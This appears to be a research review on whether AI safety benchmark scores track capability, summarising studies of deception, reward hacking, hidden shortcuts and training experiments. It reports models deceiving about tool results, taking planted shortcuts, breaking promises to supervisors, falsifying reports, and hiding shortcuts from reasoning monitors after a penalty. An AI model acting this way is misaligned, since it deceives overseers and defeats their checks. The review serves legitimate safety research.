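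Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than their stated subject. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A biased model may guess the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A researcher who used BBQ accuracy as the only safety measure would probably conclude that capability makes models safer.

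Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks in which another AI model grades free-form answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure.

Even the same set of answers can give different correlations, depending on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on a benchmark that asks whether records of AI behaviour are safe or unsafe. The official score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU. The correlation was only +0.16 when they scored the same answers by how often a model recognised safe records as safe. The official score gives little credit for recognising safe records, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

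Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not show that safety benchmarks are badly made. Safety may consist of many separate behaviours, in which case there is no reason to expect a model that keeps secrets to be good at avoiding stereotypes. But weak agreement also means that a correlation between capability and "risk" is a correlation with one particular test, and is little evidence of how capability correlates with scores on other tests.

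### Deception and shortcuts

Tests of how models behave while carrying out tasks give equally mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between Arena ratings and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated and least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but safer than most.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested nine models for deception, such as claiming to have downloaded a file that did not exist. Each task had a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, such as a threat to replace the model or a gap in the checking. Four of the models illustrate how much the results varied:

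| Model | Tool use, induced | Coding, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 28% | 55% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 58% | 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 55% | 40% | 3% | over 99% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 37% | 32% | 2% | 48% |

Under inducement, Claude Opus 5, the larger and newer of the two Claude models, deceived about half as often as Haiku when reporting tool results, but more than twice as often when coding. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between deception in the two kinds of task was −0.13, so no capability score could have predicted both well. The inducements mattered just as much as the kind of task, since Grok 4.5 looked far more honest than Opus 5 on the neutral long tasks but less honest under inducement.

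Studies of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, have also had mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it by how much worse an AI agent's code does on hidden tests than on tests the agent can see. Stronger models had smaller gaps. But a weaker model may write code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones without trying to cheat, so lack of skill may explain part of this trend.

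*BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids some of this problem by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and checking whether agents take them. The rates ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, so strong models can still take shortcuts. *SpecBench* and *BAITBENCH* may disagree because they measure different things or tested different models.

Shortcuts can also become more effective as they become rarer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), weaker models were more likely to take shortcuts on maths and science problems that they could not solve properly (correlation with accuracy −0.86), but stronger models' shortcuts more often produced answers that counted as correct. Similarly, in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which tested ten model variants, greater capability changed the kind of misbehaviour without eliminating it. Some of the stronger models favoured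 roundabout methods that hid what they were doing.

A rate of misbehaviour is therefore an incomplete measure of risk. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests multiplying it by the harm that each incident causes:

expected harm = rate of misbehaviour × harm per incident

If a new, more capable model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time, expected harm rises by 50%. Safety scores that measure only how often models misbehave would still correlate positively with capability.

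### How few independent models there are

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows that we can learn little from a small number of models, however many questions they answer. Gringras asked six models medical questions, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor asking about a similar case, and collected 3,600 responses. Gringras ranked the models by safety training in advance and predicted that those with more of it would withhold more from patients than from doctors.

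One model returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison. Across the other five, the correlation between safety training and withholding was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.85, which includes very strong negative and positive correlations. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and only five of those give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so a weaker correlation could not have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

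The same study did find that the models withheld more from patients than from doctors on average (p = 0.003). It could detect this because it had 22 pairs of questions, each with a patient's and a doctor's version. It had only five data points for comparing which models withhold most, one per model, and more questions would not have added any.

A sample of 40 models can have the same problem if, like the descendants of one base model, many of them are related. Suppose that 40 models come from five developers with eight models each, and that the safety scores of two models from the same developer correlate at 0.6. For estimating the average safety score, the sample is worth about eight independent models:

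independent equivalent = number of models ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

40 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 40 ÷ 5.2 = 7.7

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to test questions that share a template. For a correlation between capability and safety, the loss depends on how similar related models are in both, so the product of the two within-group correlations approximately replaces the 0.6 in the formula. If capability also correlates at 0.6 within developers, the product is 0.36 and the 40 models are worth about 11 independent models. If each developer's models are all equally capable, the 40 are worth about eight. The loss is smaller if every developer sells both weak and strong models.

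The next table shows the range of true correlations that would be compatible with an observed correlation of zero.

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| 11 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |

A within-group correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but AI models resemble each other closely. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the results of 17 models on individual questions about images correlated at 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models judging software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. These figures describe answers to single questions, and overall safety scores may be less alike, but the figures suggest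 that even models from different companies are not fully independent.

This affects the one pooled correlation in Wang and colleagues' study that differed clearly from zero, the one for jailbreaks. They calculated its interval, 0.03 to 0.60, by resampling the 41 models one at a time, as if they were unrelated. The interval would include zero if the 41 models were equivalent to 33 or fewer independent ones. With an average of 3.4 models per developer, a product of just 0.1 in the formula would be enough. Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families, which gives a more realistic margin of error.

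### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Despite these problems, correlations across existing models are often the only affordable evidence about the systems that people use. Training a leading model repeatedly with different amounts of safety training would cost too much, and outsiders don't have the data or code to do it. These experiments usually have to use smaller models, which may behave differently.

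A correlation can also support a forecast without revealing a cause, just as IQ scores could help a youth service decide where to send its drug workers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used nearly 100 public models to predict complex abilities from standard benchmark scores, without training any new models. It also published predictions for future models so that others could check them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses existing models to estimate the best performance models reach after a given amount of initial training, and tests whether that limit is stable over time.

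Forecasts of risk can work in the same way. Measuring how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous requires trials with human participants, which can take months, and developers may release another model before the results are ready. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using trials of older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to this help, then using a new model's scores to estimate its danger. Researchers would run further trials only as spot checks and on models with worrying forecasts.

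*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, including deceiving users about tool use. One of its methods fits a line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier GPT-5 models' rates of misbehaviour in tests and their rates in real use, then uses that line to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in real use from its test results. This comparison improves on most of the others because all the models come from one developer and the outcome is behaviour in real conversations.

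Forecasts like these depend on new models resembling old ones. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve, and suggest using correlations to identify them. But if developers change how they train models, a problem that used to shrink as models improved may stop shrinking. Among Wang and colleagues' first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to blackmail and leak more, but among the 19 models they added, the correlation was only +0.07.

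## What training experiments and checkpoints show about AI models

Nobody can raise the same child twice, once with cannabis and once without, but developers can train two copies of one checkpoint differently:

effect of the change in training = behaviour of the changed copy − behaviour of the unchanged copy

Copies of a model start out more alike than identical twins. Developers can also repeat a whole training run to see how much the result varies by chance. Saved checkpoints serve the same purpose as repeated IQ tests in a cohort study, except that researchers can give an early checkpoint a test they invented later.

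Training experiments show that using different training text can change a model's risk score a lot while barely changing its capability score. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, and much of it comes from a single run of one OpenAI model.

### Insecure code and two controls

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

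To check whether this result came from extra training on any code wearing away the model's earlier safety training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on secure code. These copies did not start misbehaving in general, and neither did copies fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational. So the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the misbehavior. The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that puts security holes in a user's program without being asked.

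It would have been very hard to show this by comparing released models, because developers do not normally release three versions of a model that differ only in whether their training examples contained insecure code and for what reason.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Ren and colleagues compared chat models and found that the more capable ones nearly always had more knowledge useful for biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether greater capability has to come with more of this knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied only the training text.

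The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they searched the text for terms associated with dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents first, so the filter removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model had the same amount of training.

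The standard test of this knowledge has four options per question, and a program that always picks the longest one gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

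The correlation across released models is therefore not inevitable, because it exists at least partly as a result of developers training their most capable models on nearly everything, including dangerous biology.

The filtered models also still lacked the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But they could use dangerous information when the question included a passage containing it, so a low score on a knowledge test is less reassuring for a model that can search the web.

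O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology. They expected this to lower the models' scores further, but it often raised them. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biological language to exploit quirks of the test.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Models are also trained on a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size on different amounts and kinds of this text. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, in which an AI system behaves either well or badly in a high-stakes situation.

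Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
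| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows are the best comparison. Both models were trained on the same amount of synthetic text, about 1% of the total, with roughly 2,800 documents for each of the same 2,671 scenarios. Only the behaviour in the documents differed. The models ended up 42 points apart on those scenarios and 34 points apart on the others.

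The second row is harder to interpret because the filter changed several things at once. It removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage, including many that mentioned AI only in passing or described fictional robots, and training repeated other documents to make up the difference. Any of these changes could have contributed to the model's lower rate.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical training as assistants. When the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about AI behaving well. The model trained on text about AI behaving badly had done worse than the ordinary-text model when both were base models, but it did better after the assistant training. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that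 was trained on many examples of it.

The same experiment also produced a correlation between capability and risk. Across seven capability tests, the finished model trained on ordinary text averaged 0.49 and the one that had read about AI behaving well averaged 0.45. Someone who knew nothing about their training would see that the more capable model made more bad choices, and might blame capability. The added documents are a better explanation:

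lower capability ← documents about AI behaving well → fewer bad choices

This is the confounder diagram, with training text in place of family disadvantage. The left-hand arrow is less certain, because a four-point gap between two models could be partly chance.

Timing mattered as well as quantity. Tice and colleagues trained one version of the base model with the good documents added only in the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic documents. Without the extra instructions, the finished assistant chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were there throughout. A study that recorded only how much of this text each model was trained on would miss most of what affected the models' behavior.

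### How much two identical runs can differ

Tice and colleagues trained each of their four models only once, because a single run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their published margins of error come from asking the questions in eight different formats, so they measure how much the wording matters, but not how much the model would change if the researchers trained it again.

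Suppose that repeated runs of the same recipe vary with an SD of 5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would then have an SD of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, and a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × 7.1 = 13.9 points

The rise from 45% to 51% would then mean very little, and the fall from 45% to 31% would be borderline, but the fall from 45% to 9% would still be far too large to be chance. Running each recipe five times would reduce the margin to 6.2 points, but comparing two recipes this way would take 200,000 chip-hours.

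The SD of 5 is only an assumption, and Tice and colleagues cite research that found training to be surprisingly stable from run to run. But their experiment is not fully independent of the one on dangerous biology, because they took their unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues. Any peculiarity of that training run would affect both sets of results.

Reinforcement learning can be much less stable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward. Before training, it always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some copies claimed to be other models, one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China, and many claimed to be conscious or to have feelings.

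Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model reward itself probably magnifies accidental differences that a fixed scoring program would dampen. Still, a researcher who trained the model only once could have reported any of these personalities as the effect of the method.

### Checkpoints from one run of o3

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way.

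*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to separate them. The researchers took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might have recognised a test if the preferences were stated in its instructions.

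Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise (odds ratio 2.1). At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by 68. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward, and it even broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

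A larger study of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, used four checkpoints and 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This is a useful control because, if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, we would expect all of the comparisons to change.

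To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party in most cases. But on three of four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. If the method is biased towards the grader, it could exaggerate how much any one checkpoint favours the grader, but a constant bias would not explain the increase from early to late checkpoints.

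### What else changed during the run

A later checkpoint has had more reinforcement learning than an earlier one, but it is also more skilled and may reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the trend. But the additional reinforcement learning combines tasks, rewards and hours of practice, and the order of the checkpoints doesn't show which of these mattered.

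To find out, a developer would have to return to the early checkpoint and continue its training in several ways. In this invented example, the developer varies two ingredients and measures how often the model sides with the grader:

| | Tests that are hard to cheat | Tests that are easy to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10% | 12% |
| Long reasoning | 13% | 30% |

Suppose the original run began with short reasoning and sound tests and ended with long reasoning and weak tests. The rate would rise from 10% to 30% between its first and last checkpoints. Weak tests alone add 2 points and long reasoning alone adds 3, so the remaining 15 points appear only when the model has both. Nobody could work out this breakdown from those two checkpoints, however carefully they tested them.

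Højmark and colleagues come closer to isolating a single factor by testing two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained the models on coding tasks in which they could earn rewards by editing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

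This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more attentive to graders in general. But the comparison was with the original models, which had no extra reinforcement learning. A comparison with copies trained just as much on tasks where cheating was impossible would show how much of the increase came from the cheating.

Different stages of training may also matter for different behaviours. Google DeepMind applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, to a Gemini model that had completed only its initial training. Most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from initial training and supervised fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warn against assuming the same of other companies' models. The finding doesn't contradict the o3 result, since a model could learn to refuse dangerous requests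 from examples and learn to please graders later.

### The prediction about varied training

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for good answers without the model thinking about rewards. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, proposes that a model is more likely to think about rewards when its training tasks are more varied. The model gets little practice with a trick that suits only one task, while working out what the grader rewards helps on almost all of them.

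An invented example shows the size of the advantage. Suppose that practising the general strategy on one task is worth 10% as much practice on every other task, while for task-specific skills the figure is 1%. With 50 tasks, the effective practice per task is:

general strategy: 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9

task-specific skill: 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.5

With a single task, neither strategy has an advantage. With 50 tasks, the model learns the general strategy about four times as fast as the other. The ratio is the same if the developer divides a fixed amount of computation among the tasks.

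The conclusion from the simulations in *Physics of RL* depends on the assumptions that thinking about rewards helps on average and that this skill transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. One commenter objects that if a model needs the task-specific skill anyway, thinking about the grader may be extra work with no benefit. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic.

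Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more formal account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

If the prediction is right, varied training could confound comparisons of released models. Developers may vary the tasks to make a model more capable, and the same variety may make it more inclined to please graders. Capability and reward-seeking would then rise together even if neither affected the other. A developer could test this by training copies of one checkpoint with equal computation, some on a few kinds of task and others on many. *Physics of RL* recommends experiments on small models for this purpose, and calls it "hopelessly difficult"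 to check each assumption in an existing large run.

### A failure to replicate

Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 study because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too brief or too uniform to produce the effect, or the o3 result may be peculiar to one run. The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work. Applying the method to a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please graders would help distinguish these two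 explanations. If the method found nothing in that copy either, the original null result would be weak evidence that Olmo does not seek reward.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A change in training can improve a measurement without improving the behaviour. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

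Anyone who reads the reasoning to count shortcuts finds only some of them:

shortcuts found = shortcuts taken × share mentioned

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. If a penalty teaches it to mention only 45, the number of mentioned shortcuts falls by half, but the model still takes 100. A researcher who compared checkpoints by the number mentioned would conclude that the training had worked. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

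Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints for reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. The researchers' main method therefore compares what a model does under different beliefs, rather than relying on what it writes.

The ranges also show that the two checkpoints behaved almost identically in these tests, although they differed widely in the broken-promise test. The trend across the o3 run therefore depends on how researchers measure reward-seeking.

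### Small models and artificial tasks

The best-controlled experiments use models much less capable than the leading ones. Tice and colleagues used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which cannot do the long, complicated tasks in which misbehaviour would matter most, so they had it choose between two written options. Its choices show what it predicts an AI assistant would do, but not what it would do itself over several hours with access to a company's files.

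Their assistant training was also simpler than a leading developer's and included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the stage that seems to have changed o3. This stage may largely erase the effect of the documents about good behaviour, or the effect may survive. Tice and colleagues found that the documents did not protect models against the kind of damage that fine-tuning on insecure code causes.

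The o3 study used a much more capable model, but tested it mostly on short programming tasks. Its fine-tuning on invented documents may also have had side effects. In the broken-promise test, both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing the two versions cancels out any side effect they share, but not one that affects them differently.

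A result can weaken even between models of similar size. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour well beyond the situations it was trained on. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with their own training data. They reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on two newer models, one with 30 billion parameters. They suspect that their examples were not good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve. If so, the effect of a training method depends on how good the model already is, and an experiment on a weak model may overestimate its effect on a strong one.
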